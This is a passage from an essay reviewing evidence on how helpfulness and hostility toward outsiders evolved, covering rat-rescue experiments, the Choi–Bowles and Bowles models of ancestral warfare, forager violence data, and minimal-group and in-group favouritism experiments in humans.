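Sprague-Dawley rats freed strangers of their own strain as readily as they freed cagemates, even though they met a different stranger every day, so they don't need to know an individual to help him. But most did not free Long-Evans strangers unless they had lived with a Long-Evans rat. About two weeks with a single Long-Evans rat was enough for them to help strangers of that strain, and the effect lasted after they had lived with another Sprague-Dawley again for at least a week.

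The daily sessions did not have this effect. Rats spent up to 12 hours in the arena with unfamiliar Long-Evans rats, including some time with them out of the tube, but most never started opening the door. Living with another rat seems to encourage helping in a way that brief meetings under stress do not.

### Rats raised by another strain

A rat might also be born with a preference for its own strain, which companionship can add to. To test this, Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues placed newborn Sprague-Dawley pups in Long-Evans litters. Each pup usually had one other Sprague-Dawley with him for about the first week, before his eyes opened. After that he saw only Long-Evans rats until the researchers tested him at two months old.

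Five of the eight fostered rats that met trapped Long-Evans strangers became openers. Of the eight that met strangers of their own strain, Sprague-Dawley, only one did, and he was the only rat who had been with another Sprague-Dawley after his eyes opened. The fostered rats resembled the trapped Sprague-Dawleys in genes and appearance, but they more often helped Long-Evans rats, the strain they had lived with.

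This is the most striking comparison in the study and one of the smallest. The researchers' chi-square test gives p = 0.04, but Fisher's exact test, which suits such small groups better, gives about 0.12. The fostered rats were more anxious than the others, and those that learned to open the door took longer to start. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues had no group of pups fostered by mothers of their own strain, so they couldn't tell whether fostering itself or growing up with a different strain caused the anxiety. Anxiety alone can't easily explain the result, because fostered rats helped one strain and not the other.

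The seven groups together give stronger evidence. Of the free rats that had lived with the trapped rat's strain, 34 of 47 became openers, compared with 5 of 24 that hadn't. Other laboratories have had less consistent results. *In search of prosociality in rodents*, a 2024 review, counts seven studies of strain and familiarity, four of which found that these made a difference.

Hamilton's rule could still explain why this tendency evolved. Young wild rats normally grow up with relatives, so a rat that helps the kind of animals it has lived with will usually help its kin. Fostering breaks that link because the rat relies on experience, not relatedness itself. Capture breaks it in the same way for young honeypot ants.

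Breton, Eisner and colleagues (2022), in *Neural activation associated with outgroup helping in adolescent rats*, also found a difference by age: adolescent rats freed members of both the in-group and the out-group, while adults freed only the in-group. Young rats apparently help unfamiliar strains without having to learn to, then become more selective as they grow up. Living with another strain can prevent or reverse that change.

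### What the brain does when the outsider is trapped

A rat that ignores a trapped outsider may not notice his distress, or may notice it and not be moved to act. Ben-Ami Bartal, Breton and colleagues (2021), in *Neural correlates of ingroup bias for prosociality in rats*, looked for the difference in brain activity. They tested eight rats with a cagemate of their own strain trapped in a tube, and eight with a trapped stranger of an unfamiliar strain. Six rats in the cagemate group became openers, and none in the stranger group did. In the last session, the researchers latched the tube so that no rat could open it. They then measured c-Fos, a gene that nerve cells switch on when active, in 84 samples from each brain.

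Some brain regions were more active in tested rats than in untested ones, whether the rat in the tube was an in-group member or an outsider. These included the anterior insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, which in humans respond to other people's pain. The nucleus accumbens, a region involved in seeking rewards, was more active only in rats tested with an in-group member. It was also the only region where activity rose with how often a rat had opened the door in earlier sessions. The rats seem to have registered the outsider's distress without being motivated to help.

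In this first comparison, the in-group rat was a familiar cagemate and the out-group rat was a stranger, so familiarity rather than strain could have produced the difference. A second experiment largely avoided this problem by using only strangers. The researchers recorded activity in the nucleus accumbens of eight live rats through an optical fibre. Activity rose when the rats approached a trapped stranger of their own strain, but not when they approached one of the other strain or an empty tube. It rose even before the rats had learned to open the door, so it wasn't just a memory of past success.

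But the recordings with outsiders came from only five sessions, and all the animals were male. The researchers also didn't switch the region on or off to see whether the rats' behaviour changed, so the activity may cause rats to help, or it may just accompany their wish to be near the other rat.

### Do the rats want company?

Opening the door frees a distressed rat, but it also gives the rat that opened it a companion. If the helper only wants company, the experiments show which rats it likes to be with and provide little evidence about concern for others. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues conceded in 2021 that their brain data couldn't rule out this explanation.

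Other experiments count against the idea that rats free cagemates just for company. *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats* reports that rats given an anti-anxiety drug failed to release a trapped cagemate, though they still opened a tube to get chocolate. It also describes rats that opened a door to let a soaked rat out of a pool of water, but left the door shut when the pool was dry. A rat that just wanted company should have opened the door in both cases. In an earlier experiment, rats continued to free cagemates even when the apparatus kept the two apart afterwards.

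These results suggest that distress matters, but not that rats care about each other's welfare for its own sake. A trapped rat's distress may spread to the free rat, who then opens the door to end his own discomfort. The drug would weaken that motive too. *Animal empathy reconsidered* still leaves open whether such a rescue is full empathy or a selfish desire for contact. Whatever the motive, it isn't always strong. *Pet dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) release their trapped and distressed owners* cites an experiment by Blystad and colleagues in which rats opened the door later and less often for a trapped cagemate than for food.

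Living with a strain affects whether rats help its members, whatever their motive. They may want company and seek it from strains they have lived with, or they may want to relieve distress, their own or the other rat's, and act only when the distressed rat is from a strain they have lived with.

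## Could care and hostility have evolved together?

Rats and bonobos can help others without attacking outsiders, so helpfulness doesn't require hostility in every species. In humans, though, the two could have spread together through war. Choi and Bowles tested this possibility by simulating small groups of hunter-gatherers over tens of thousands of generations.

### The rules of the simulation

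The simulated population has 20 groups, each with 26 members of the same generation. An equivalent real group would have about 78 people of all ages, perhaps from three bands that had joined together. One imaginary gene determines whether a person is an altruist, and another determines whether they are parochial or tolerant. Of the four resulting types, tolerant non-altruists have the highest payoffs in peacetime and parochial altruists have the lowest.

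Every generation, each group meets another. If *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the shares of tolerant people in the two groups, the probability that the meeting is hostile is

*h* = 1 − *T*₁*T*₂

One very parochial group is therefore enough to prevent a peaceful meeting, however tolerant the other group is. If the meeting is peaceful, tolerant people on each side gain from tolerant people on the other. The gains Choi and Bowles have in mind are trade, help in bad years, and the use of border land that hostile neighbours would leave empty, as neighbouring weaver ant colonies do.

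Only parochial altruists fight, and the probability that a hostile meeting leads to war is the difference between the two groups' shares of them. This is because evenly matched human groups, like those of other primates, tend to avoid damaging fights. In a war, 14% of the fighters on each side die. The side with more fighters either wins or draws. If it wins, some of the losing group's survivors also die, and the proportion killed is 2.5 times the difference in the shares of fighters.

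Suppose one group of 26 has 18 parochial altruists and 5 tolerant people, and the other has 10 parochial altruists and 13 tolerant people. There is a 90% chance that their meeting is hostile, and a hostile meeting has an 8/26, or 31%, chance of leading to war. If war breaks out and the stronger group wins, it loses two or three fighters. The weaker group loses one or two fighters and then 77% of its remaining members, so about 20 of its 26 members die. The winners' offspring fill the empty places in both groups.

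After any war, the members of each group share the benefits that the altruists provide, have children in proportion to their payoffs, and die. A quarter of the children then move to a randomly chosen group. Children inherit the two genes separately, so a parochial altruist and a tolerant non-altruist are equally likely to have a child of any of the four types. With this rule, Choi and Bowles avoided building in the link between altruism and parochialism that they wanted to explain.

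### Peaceful and warlike populations

The simulated population spends most of its time near one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 15% of people are altruists, about 15% are parochial, and 4% are both. In this state, 24% of meetings are hostile. In the warlike state, about 85% of people have each trait, two thirds have both, and three quarters of meetings are hostile.

Wars are most frequent when the population is between these two states, with 40% to 70% of people being parochial altruists, because neighbouring groups then tend to differ most in their number of fighters. In the warlike state, most groups have so many fighters that they are evenly matched, and much of their hostility stops short of war. War kills 3.6% of the population in each generation. Choi and Bowles cite an estimate more than three times as high for real foragers in the distant past, so the simulation doesn't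 need an implausible amount of killing.

Chance can tip a population from either state into the other. A run of unusual matings, migrations and battles may raise the number of parochial altruists far enough for war to favour them, or lower it far enough for trade to favour tolerant people. The change can take fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. The simulation therefore doesn't imply that people had to become warlike. Having two possible states also makes the theory hard to refute with examples, since both peaceful and warlike societies fit it.

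### Why neither trait does well alone

A tolerant altruist loses out because the group gets most of what they give. The altruist's group is better off, but it can grow only by conquest, and tolerant altruists don't fight. A parochial non-altruist gives up the benefits of trade and doesn't fight either. If only a few people in a population are altruistic and hardly any are parochial, or the reverse, selection removes them.

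When enough people have both traits, some groups can conquer others. Evenly matched groups avoid war, so most wars pit a group with many parochial altruists against a group with fewer. The losers, who mostly lack one trait or both, die and are replaced by the winners' children. Parochial altruists still do worse than other people in their own group, and at most points in the simulation a person who became one would lose more than the 0.01 that an altruist contributes. The combination spreads because whole groups without enough fighters disappear, much as Darwin suggested.

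Part of this result follows from how Choi and Bowles set up the simulation. They left out a peaceful route by which altruism might spread, in which helpful groups send out more emigrants, and acknowledged that their setting was unfavourable to altruism. They also allowed only people who were both altruistic and parochial to fight. This excludes people who trade happily with the next village but would defend their own against a raid, though such people are easy to imagine. If tolerant altruists could defend their groups, altruism might not need parochialism to survive. The finding that neither trait can evolve alone therefore holds under these rules but might not under others.

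In the model, larger groups and more migration make groups more alike, which reduces both the number of wars and the share of parochial altruists. Killing more of the losing side has the opposite effect. In another version, the winners kill fewer of the losers and have children with the survivors. This favours parochial altruists even more, because the fighters become the parents. Plausible changes to what helpers lose and others gain from ordinary helping make little difference.

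### How much sacrifice war could support

In *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?*, Bowles (2009) replaced the simulation with an equation that he could fill in with real data. He considered an act that reduces a person's expected number of offspring and whose only benefit is to make their group more likely to win a war. The equation can be used to test whether war is frequent enough to support altruism, but because it has no separate trait for hostility, it can't show whether altruists have to be hostile to outsiders.

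In each generation, a group has a probability *k* of fighting a decisive war. The winner takes the loser's land and splits into two groups, and the loser disappears. A group therefore leaves one group behind if it has no war, two if it wins and none if it loses. If its probability of winning is *λ*, the expected number is

*w* = (1 − *k*) + 2*kλ*

More altruists make a group likelier to win. Bowles uses *λ*ₐ for how steeply the probability of winning rises with the share of altruists, so the benefit to the group rises at the rate 2*kλ*ₐ. The altruistic act spreads if

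*F* / (1 − *F*) > *c* / (2*kλ*ₐ) − 1/*n*

Here *c* is the reduction in an altruist's offspring, as a fraction of the average number, and *n* is the number of people in one generation of the group. *F* (usually written *F*ST) is the share of all genetic variation that lies between groups. For example, if half the groups had 60% altruists and half had 40%, *F* would be 0.04. War can't favour altruists if every group has the same share of them, so the condition is easier to meet when *F* is large. The term 1/*n* is there because altruists get a little of the benefit themselves, as members of the group they help.

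Rearranging the condition gives the largest cost that could spread:

*c** = 2*kλ*ₐ × [*F* / (1 − *F*) + 1/*n*]

Bowles applied this to Arnhem Land in northern Australia, where he had data on both genetic differences and deaths in war for foragers living near each other. *F* among seven Aboriginal groups was 0.040. Among the Murngin, one of those groups, war caused 20.7% of adult deaths between 1910 and 1930. On average, half of the groups in decisive wars lose, so *k* is twice the share of deaths due to war, or 0.414. With *λ*ₐ set at 2 and *n* at 26,

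*c** = 2 × 0.414 × 2 × (0.040/0.960 + 1/26) = 0.133

An act could therefore spread even if it reduced a person's expected offspring by up to about 13%. The table gives the results for the Murngin and two nearby groups with fewer deaths in war. The last column leaves out 1/*n*, as if the groups were very large.

| Group | Share of adult deaths due to war | Largest cost, groups of 26 | Largest cost, very large groups |
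|---|---|---|---|
| Murngin | 0.207 | 0.133 | 0.069 |
| Tiwi | 0.100 | 0.064 | 0.033 |
| Anbara | 0.045 | 0.029 | 0.015 |

Even the smallest of these costs matters in evolution. If altruists lost 3% of their offspring and nothing made up for it, their share of a group would fall from 90% to 10% in about 150 generations. To illustrate what fighting might cost, Bowles imagined warriors who have a 20% chance of dying in every war their group wins, while non-altruists in the group survive. If war causes 14% of all deaths, the average across his sources, the extra cost to the warriors is 0.028. With groups of 26 members, the figures for all three Arnhem Land groups imply that altruism could evolve despite that cost, though only just for the Anbara.

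Nobody knows the right value of *λ*ₐ, and Bowles says there is no way to measure it for foragers. A value of 2 means that a group with ten percentage points more altruists than its enemy wins about 60% of the time. The costs in the table are proportional to *λ*ₐ, so if it were 1, they would all halve, and war on the scale that the Anbara experienced could no longer support the altruism of Bowles's imaginary warriors.

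### Hidden benefits and hidden relatives

Models of this kind may explain less altruism than they seem to. Rusch (2014), in *The Evolutionary Interplay of Intergroup Conflict and Altruism in Humans*, reviewed them and warned that fighters may benefit directly from fighting, and that assumptions about the form and frequency of wars can unintentionally make group-mates closely related.

In the table, the largest cost for the Murngin is 0.133 in groups of 26 and 0.069 in very large groups. The difference, 0.064, is the direct benefit the altruist gets because their own group is more likely to survive. It offsets nearly half of the apparent sacrifice. The remaining 0.069 is still a large cost, so direct benefits reduce the altruism in this example without removing it. In the simulation by Choi and Bowles, the risk of death far outweighs the direct benefit.

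That margin depends on how people fought. In the simulation, even the winners of a war lose 14% of their fighters. But Choi and Bowles think that most ancestral fighting resembled chimpanzee border conflicts more than modern war. If human raiders, like chimpanzees, attacked mainly when they greatly outnumbered a victim, fighting was less of a sacrifice, and self-interest might explain much of it.

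Relatedness is harder to see, because nobody in the simulation recognises or favours kin. Choi and Bowles argue that kinship doesn't explain their result, since groups are fairly large, a quarter of each generation moves away, and people choose mates at random within the group. This rules out a preference for close family, but three quarters of children stay where they were born, and after a war the winners' children refill the losing group, where they would take about 20 of the 26 places in the earlier example. Two members of such a group are more likely to share gene variants than two people picked at random from all 20 groups, which is what relatedness means in Hamilton's rule.

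The same problem affects many other theories. *The evolution of altruism and the serial rediscovery of the role of relatedness* reviewed the 200 most influential papers on how altruism evolves and found 43 models whose creators credited something other than kin selection or denied that relatedness mattered. All 43 assumed that individuals reproduce and interact locally, so neighbours tend to be relatives.

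Bowles describes his condition as a counterpart of Hamilton's rule in which genetic difference between groups replaces relatedness. On this reading, war still matters because it determines which groups of relatives get the land. But the model then explains how people came to make sacrifices for group-mates who were slightly more genetically similar to them than their enemies were, not for companions who were unrelated to them in any sense.

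### Models with different rules

Laurent Lehmann and Marcus Feldman published another model of war in 2008, which replaced altruism and parochialism with belligerence and bravery. A belligerent individual makes their group more likely to attack another, and a brave one makes it more likely to win. Separating the two is useful because people who are eager to start wars aren't necessarily good at fighting them. Lehmann and Feldman also gave the two sexes different roles, and victory could bring a young man's group additional resources or mates. According to *Intrafamily and intragenomic conflicts in human warfare*, their results suggest that kin selection could lead young men to take risks in war even in large groups, where average relatedness is low. If so, explaining bravery doesn't require a mechanism separate from Hamilton's rule.

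Victory can also benefit a group without wiping out the losers. Lehmann (2011), in *The Demographic Benefits of Belligerence and Bravery*, compared two ways a group might benefit from winning. In one, the winning group splits and moves into the defeated group's land, roughly as in Choi and Bowles's models. In the other, the winners take resources from the losers and can support more people for a while. The second is closer to what happened at Ngogo, where the chimpanzees raised more infants after they took over their neighbours' land.

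The 2011 model by Julián García and Jeroen van den Bergh stays closer to the original idea, with selection acting both within and between groups. Silva and Mace, in *Inter-Group Conflict and Cooperation*, place it among models in which groups compete for food, mates or territory, and altruism towards the in-group evolves alongside hostility to outsiders. They treat these as models of both cultural and genetic change. Including cultural change loosens one of the harshest requirements of the simulation, because even if most members of a defeated group survive, their customs can vanish if they join the winners. Cultural differences between groups are also usually larger than genetic ones, so Bowles thinks his argument applies even more strongly to learned customs.

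Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod's 2006 model has no war between groups. Individuals live on a grid, and each has one of four visible colours. They inherit one rule for treating neighbours of their own colour and another for treating neighbours of other colours. Helping reduces the helper's chance of reproducing and raises the recipient's chance by more. Offspring settle next to their parents and usually inherit both their colour and their rules. Individuals cannot give up some of their own chance of reproducing to harm others.

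Even so, about three quarters of the individuals end up helping only their own colour. Neighbours of the same colour are often relatives, so helping them often means helping carriers of the same rules. Individuals who help everyone also help strangers who give nothing in return. Hammond and Axelrod called the winning rule ethnocentric, but it amounts to in-group favouritism, because the individuals who follow it withhold help from outsiders but don't harm them. Their model shows that favouritism can evolve without war, but it can't explain why anyone would risk death to attack outsiders.

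### How often did foragers fight?

*Parochial Altruism* concludes that the Choi and Bowles model is logically consistent if its assumptions about the frequency, brutality and form of ancestral conflicts are correct. It describes the evidence for those assumptions as mixed. When the other values in Bowles's equation are taken from Arnhem Land, war must cause about 5% of deaths for altruism with a fitness cost of 0.03 to spread. Most of his 23 estimates of the share of deaths caused by war are higher than 5%.

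Fifteen of the estimates come from skeletons and eight from accounts of recent foragers. Violence accounts for an average of 14% of deaths in each set, but the sites vary widely. The figure is 46% at one cemetery in Nubia, in the Nile valley, 3% at another cemetery nearby, and zero at Gobero in Niger. Ten of the 15 archaeological estimates come from the last 10,000 years, which is too late for most of the evolution that the model is supposed to explain.

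Bones are a poor record of war in any period. People may be more likely to publish a study of skeletons that show signs of violence, which would make the estimates too high. But many wounds leave no mark on bone. Bowles cites studies of arrow wounds that United States Army surgeons treated in the nineteenth century, in which fewer than a third of the arrows had struck bone. Archaeologists also can't always tell whether the killer belonged to another group, and killings within a group aren't evidence for the theory.

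*Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands* (Fry and Söderberg, 2013) examined every deadly incident in the earliest good accounts of 21 mobile forager societies, 148 incidents in all. The societies came from a standard sample that anthropologists use to compare cultures. Where the accounts were clear, 55% of incidents involved one killer and one victim. Half of all the incidents arose from personal motives such as jealousy, insults or revenge on a particular killer. Disputes between groups accounted for 50 incidents, about a third, but 38 of these came from a single society, the Tiwi. In the other 20 societies, such disputes accounted for only about 15% of incidents. Ten of the 21 societies had no incident with more than one killer.

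Fry and Söderberg conclude that most killings in mobile forager societies are homicides, a few are feuds and a minority are war. They had expected this pattern because mobile foragers live in small bands with no leader who can order others to fight. People have relatives in neighbouring bands and often move between them. There is little property to steal, and a band that quarrels with another can usually walk away. Fry and Söderberg also accuse Bowles of counting deaths that had nothing to do with war between foragers, including murders by settlers and armed ranchers.

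Bowles (2013), in *Comment on Fry and Soderberg*, replies that his equation uses the share of all deaths that war caused, whereas Fry and Söderberg report the share of killings. Suppose that 30 of every 100 people in a society die by violence and that outsiders kill ten of them. War then causes a minority of the killings but 10% of all deaths, which is enough for altruism to spread even when it considerably reduces the altruist's own reproductive success. If only three in 100 die by violence and outsiders kill two of them, war causes most of the killings but only 2% of all deaths, which is probably too few for such altruism to spread. To take a real case, the Tiwi are exceptionally violent in Fry and Söderberg's sample, but their rate of death in war is below average in Bowles's data.

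This reply is correct about the equation, but it doesn't supply the missing numbers. The counts of killings can't show whether war passed the 5% mark, because they don't include deaths from other causes. On the charge about settlers, Bowles says that only two of his 23 estimates include deaths in conflicts with people who weren't foragers. Excluding those two lowers his overall average only from 14% to 13%.

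The two sides also disagree about what counts as war. Bowles includes any killing in which members of one group cooperate to kill a member of another, even if the motive is jealousy or revenge. He argues that motives don't affect which group's genes spread. This is sensible for a model of natural selection, but some of these killings may be so personal that they are weak evidence of hostility to people because they are outsiders, which is half of what parochial altruism is meant to explain.

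Recent mobile foragers may also differ from ancestral ones. Bowles points out that some ancient foragers settled in rich places along rivers and coasts, and that evidence from settled fishing peoples in British Columbia suggests a lot of fighting. Fry and Söderberg left such societies out. Recent foragers have also lived in an unusually stable climate, whereas the upheavals of the last ice age may have forced strangers into contact.

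Contact with states could bias recent evidence in either direction. Every society in Fry and Söderberg's sample lived under at least the formal authority of a state, and Bowles thinks this suppressed fighting. Other researchers have argued that contact with expanding states caused much of the fighting that outsiders later recorded. The political scientist Gat (2015) rejects this idea, along with the older view that people were basically peaceful until they settled and began farming. Australia is important here because its Aboriginal peoples lived as foragers across a whole continent. Choi and Bowles mention a battle there between two alliances with about 700 fighters, far more than a small band could raise.

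Later studies have strengthened the case that some foragers fought long before states existed. In 2016 Marta Mirazón Lahr and colleagues described skeletons about 10,000 years old from Nataruk, near Lake Turkana in Kenya. Ten of the 12 most complete skeletons had injuries that they interpreted as signs of a violent death, though other researchers dispute some of these interpretations. In 2021 Isabelle Crevecoeur and colleagues re-examined the Nubian cemetery at Jebel Sahaba and found wounds on 41 of 61 skeletons. Some of the wounds had healed, which suggests repeated attacks over the years rather than a single massacre.

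Repeated raids are closer to what the models assume. But both sites were beside water, where food may have been plentiful enough to be worth defending, so they are weak evidence about bands that roamed dry country. War was probably common among some ancestral foragers at some times. Bowles says this is enough for his argument if the groups with more altruists usually won, but we can't tell from skeletons whether they did.

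### Child care and food as rival explanations

Human cooperation may owe more to raising children and finding food than to war. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* names both as competing explanations. The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy is the best-known supporter of the child-rearing explanation. Human children depend on others for many years, and a mother often has another baby before her last child can feed itself. She can raise more children if grandmothers, older children and other adults help. Selection would then favour children who are good at attracting care and adults who are willing to give it.

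The psychologist Michael Tomasello has emphasised the need to cooperate to get food. If people can catch large animals or gather certain foods only by working together, each of them needs the others to do well. If a hunter takes more than his share, others may not want to hunt with him again. Much of this cooperation benefits everyone involved, so it isn't altruism in the biological sense, but it could produce people who care what happens to their partners.

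Both explanations can account for close cooperation within a group without requiring an enemy, but neither explains by itself why people would make sacrifices to harm outsiders. Chimpanzees complicate the comparison because they cooperate against neighbouring groups even though they do not raise their young communally. However, humans cooperate in many more ways than chimpanzees do, and shared child care is one of the clearest differences between the two species.

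The explanations could all be partly right. People who had already become cooperative by raising children or hunting together would have made better allies in a war, and war could then have spread their habits. In that case, care would have come first, and war would have influenced who received it. The order matters to whether care and hostility are inseparable, but archaeologists can't determine it from bones and tools, which show violent deaths far more clearly than who looked after whose children.

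## What experiments show about people and their groups

Old bones can show that one person killed another, but not whether the killer wanted to protect companions or hurt an enemy. Researchers can separate these motives in living people by giving them money and letting them choose, for example, whether to keep it, give it to members of their own group, or spend it to reduce what outsiders receive. If people mainly want to help their own side, few should pay to harm outsiders when they could help their group just as much without doing so.

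The experiments can show whether people today combine help and hostility as the evolutionary model leads us to expect, but they can't test the model directly. Choi and Bowles measured sacrifice in lost offspring, and nobody knows how giving up a few pounds in a laboratory compares with risking death in a raid.

### Groups made from a label

Around 1970 the social psychologist Henri Tajfel set out to find how little it takes for people to favour their own group. He planned to start with groups so minimal that nobody would discriminate, then add features until they did. *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination* (1970) reports that people favoured their own group even when the groups were minimal.

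In the best-known experiments, boys of 14 and 15 guessed how many dots were on a screen, or said whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. The researchers told each boy that his answers had placed him in one of two groups, but they had assigned the groups at random. None of the boys knew who else was in his group. Psychologists call this a minimal group, because its members share only a label, with no history or contact.

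Each boy then divided money between pairs of other boys, whom he knew only by code number and group. He could never give any to himself. For each pair he picked one column from a table of payoffs. Blank (2003), in *Identifying Dominant Allocation Strategies of Individuals in the Minimal Group Paradigm*, gives this example:

| Recipient | | | | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
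| Own group | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 |
| Other group | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 19 | 21 | 23 | 25 |

The right-hand column gives both boys the most money, but the outsider gets more than the chooser's group-mate. The middle column gives them 13 each. The left-hand column gives the group-mate the largest lead, but he gets 7 when he could have had 19. A textbook chapter from Lumen Learning gives 8 for the group-mate and 3 for the outsider as an example of what the boys chose.

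Participants also saw the table with the labels swapped, because one choice doesn't reveal a strategy. In the swapped table, the group-mate's row runs from 1 to 25 and the outsider's from 7 to 19, so the right-hand column gives the group-mate both the most money and the largest lead. Someone who wants their group to have the most money picks the right-hand column in both tables, while someone who wants it to be ahead picks the right-hand column in the swapped table and the left-hand column in the original. Someone who wants equality picks the middle column both times.

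In *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, Tajfel and Turner (1979) reported that participants reliably favoured their own group, although fairness also influenced them. Those who showed favouritism cared more about getting ahead of the other group than about getting the most money. The favouritism persisted even when researchers told participants that the groups were random.

Another of their results comes closer to hostility. Participants chose smaller totals when dividing money between two outsiders than between two members of their own group, even though no insider could have received the money they withheld.

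These averages hide large differences between people. Blank sorted 32 participants by the strategy that best described their choices on a shortened version of the table. About half put fairness first. Seven mainly sought the largest lead for their own group, and two sought the largest lead for the other group. Some of the participants who seemed fair may have been choosing at random, since random choices also average out near the middle. *Utilitarianism in minimal-group decision making is less common than equality-based morality*, a 2020 study that used simpler tables, also found that people chose equality more often than the largest total.

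Preferring 7 and 1 to 19 and 25 leaves an outsider worse off, but it also gives the group-mate less, while the person choosing loses nothing. It therefore falls short of out-group hostility in the strict sense. The participants are also handing out gains of different sizes. In the open textbook chapter *Minimal Group Effect*, Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas note that some studies find less discrimination when people distribute penalties such as fines, while others find no difference.

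The boys may also have discriminated because they thought the experimenters wanted them to. The researchers had told them little except that there were two groups. Tajfel and Turner replied that very few participants guessed the hypothesis, and that those who did often didn't act on it. They added that if a hint is enough to make people compete, researchers still have to explain why a hint doesn't make them cooperate just as easily.

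This is a good reply to the charge that the effect is an illusion, but it doesn't show that labels matter as much outside the laboratory. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026), a critique of how social psychologists portray human nature, points out that the participants couldn't consider merit, need or past dealings. Labels may matter much less when people have that information.

The effect extends beyond Western schoolboys. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup that found favouritism between minimal groups, to varying degrees, in all 20 countries it covered.

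### How much people favour their own

*In-group favoritism in cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) combined the results of many experiments in which people could give something up to help someone else. On average, people were more cooperative with members of their own group by 0.32 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. If cooperation follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen person dealing with an insider will be more cooperative than a randomly chosen person dealing with an outsider about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if groups made no difference.

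A gap like this could come from extra kindness to insiders, extra harshness to outsiders, or both. One test adds a third kind of partner, a stranger whose group isn't mentioned. If people are hostile to outsiders, they should treat outsiders worse than these strangers. *Prosociality as a foundation for intergroup conflict* (De Dreu, Fariña and colleagues, 2022) reports that people are about equally likely to withhold cooperation from outsiders and from these strangers. Balliet and colleagues likewise attributed the gap to favouritism towards insiders.

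People show a similar pattern with real nations. In *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (2021), Romano, Sutter and colleagues had more than 18,000 people play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by keeping their money, but both do better if both give than if both keep it. The partner was a fellow citizen, a foreigner or someone of unknown nationality. According to *Behavioral evidence for global consciousness transcending national parochialism* (2023), people significantly favoured their fellow citizens in 39 of the 42 countries, and to a similar degree in each.

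That consistency is a problem for theories that favouritism depends on how well a country's laws and government work, how common infectious disease is, or how widespread the major world religions are. None of these factors predicted the differences between countries. In the 20-country study of minimal groups, however, individualism and how effective the government was did predict the strength of favouritism. Perhaps national loyalty works differently from loyalty to an arbitrary label, or perhaps one of the results won't replicate.

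Participants in the 42-nation study could refuse to help a foreigner but couldn't pay to harm one, so the study measured only favouritism. *Parochial trust and cooperation across 17 societies* (Romano, Balliet and colleagues, 2017) considered harm too, and found that people were more motivated to trust and cooperate with their own group than to hurt the other group.

### Expecting favours to be returned

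Tajfel and Turner attributed favouritism to self-esteem. People get part of their sense of worth from the groups they belong to, so they want those groups to compare well with others. This would explain why some participants accepted less money for their group to put it ahead of the other.

The Japanese social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi proposed a different explanation, which psychologists call bounded generalised reciprocity. People have long depended on groups whose members help each other. The person who receives a favour may never repay it, but others in the group will if the helper has a good reputation. Someone who refuses to help may lose that reputation and, with it, the group's help. People therefore tend to treat insiders as if a kindness will be returned and a refusal will count against them. They don't expect this from outsiders, so they have less reason to be generous to them,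 even if they don't dislike them.

If Yamagishi's explanation is right, favouritism should shrink when nobody can return the favour. In Tajfel's experiments each boy depended on the others for his own payment, so he might have favoured his group-mates in the hope that they would favour him. In 1993 Yamagishi and colleagues removed that hope by paying some participants a fixed sum, whatever anyone else chose. Those participants stopped favouring their own group.

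The meta-analysis by Balliet and colleagues mostly supports him. The effect size for favouritism was 0.42 in games where each player's payoff depended on the other's choices, and 0.19 in games where one person decided how much to give another. Favouritism was also stronger when both people knew each other's group than when only one of them did. A giver can't be trying to meet a recipient's expectations of favouritism if the recipient doesn't know they share a group.

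Other experiments support the same conclusion. *Parochial Altruism* describes one by Dorrough and colleagues in which people played repeatedly with insiders or outsiders. They cooperated equally with both at first, and strongly favoured their own group only after they had gradually come to expect more from it. De Dreu and colleagues describe another in which researchers led children and adults in the United States and Germany to expect that they would cooperate with members of the other group. This reduced their bias in favour of their own arbitrary group.

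People still favour insiders slightly when they can expect nothing in return (an effect of 0.19). That might be a habit carried over from ordinary life, where people usually return favours, or a weak form of care for the group. The evidence doesn't show which. But if Yamagishi is largely right, people do much of what they do for their groups because they expect to gain from it, which makes it closer to the parochial cooperation of chimpanzees than to altruism.

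### Whom bystanders protect

Bernhard, Fischbacher and Fehr's 2006 experiment involved the Wolimbka and the Ngenika, two small communities in the highlands of Papua New Guinea that were distinct but not enemies. It tested whether people would pay to punish unfairness towards someone else, and whether that depended on which group each person belonged to.

Three people took part in each game. The first received 10 kina, the local currency, and could share it with the second, who had nothing. The third, a bystander, had 5 kina and could spend some of it to punish the first. Each kina the bystander spent took 3 kina from the first person. The second person received none of that money, so punishment could protect people in that position only by deterring others from being stingy.

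Bernhard and colleagues tested four combinations of groups, one in which all three people came from the same group and three in which a different person was the outsider. The victim's group mattered most. Bystanders punished far more when the victim was one of their own, whether the person who had kept the money was an insider or an outsider. If bystanders were mainly hostile to outsiders, the group of the person who had kept the money should have mattered most.

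The first person also shared less when the bystander was from their own group, and seemed to expect that bystander to go easy on them.

Bystanders gave up money to defend insiders but neglected outsiders who suffered the same treatment. This is parochial altruism only in the broader sense, without hostility. An outsider in such a community might be in danger even though nobody wished them harm, because few people would step in.

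### Separating love from hate

In early laboratory conflicts, players could help their own group only by also hurting the other group, so their motives were as ambiguous as in real conflicts. In 2008 Nir Halevy, Gary Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv designed a game that also let players help their group without hurting the other.

Two groups of three people play a game. Each player receives 10 tokens and can keep them or put any number into either of two pools. The table shows the monetary effect of each token.

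| Use of one token | Player who uses it | Each of the two companions | Each of the three outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Within-group pool | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Between-group pool | +1 | +1 | −1 |

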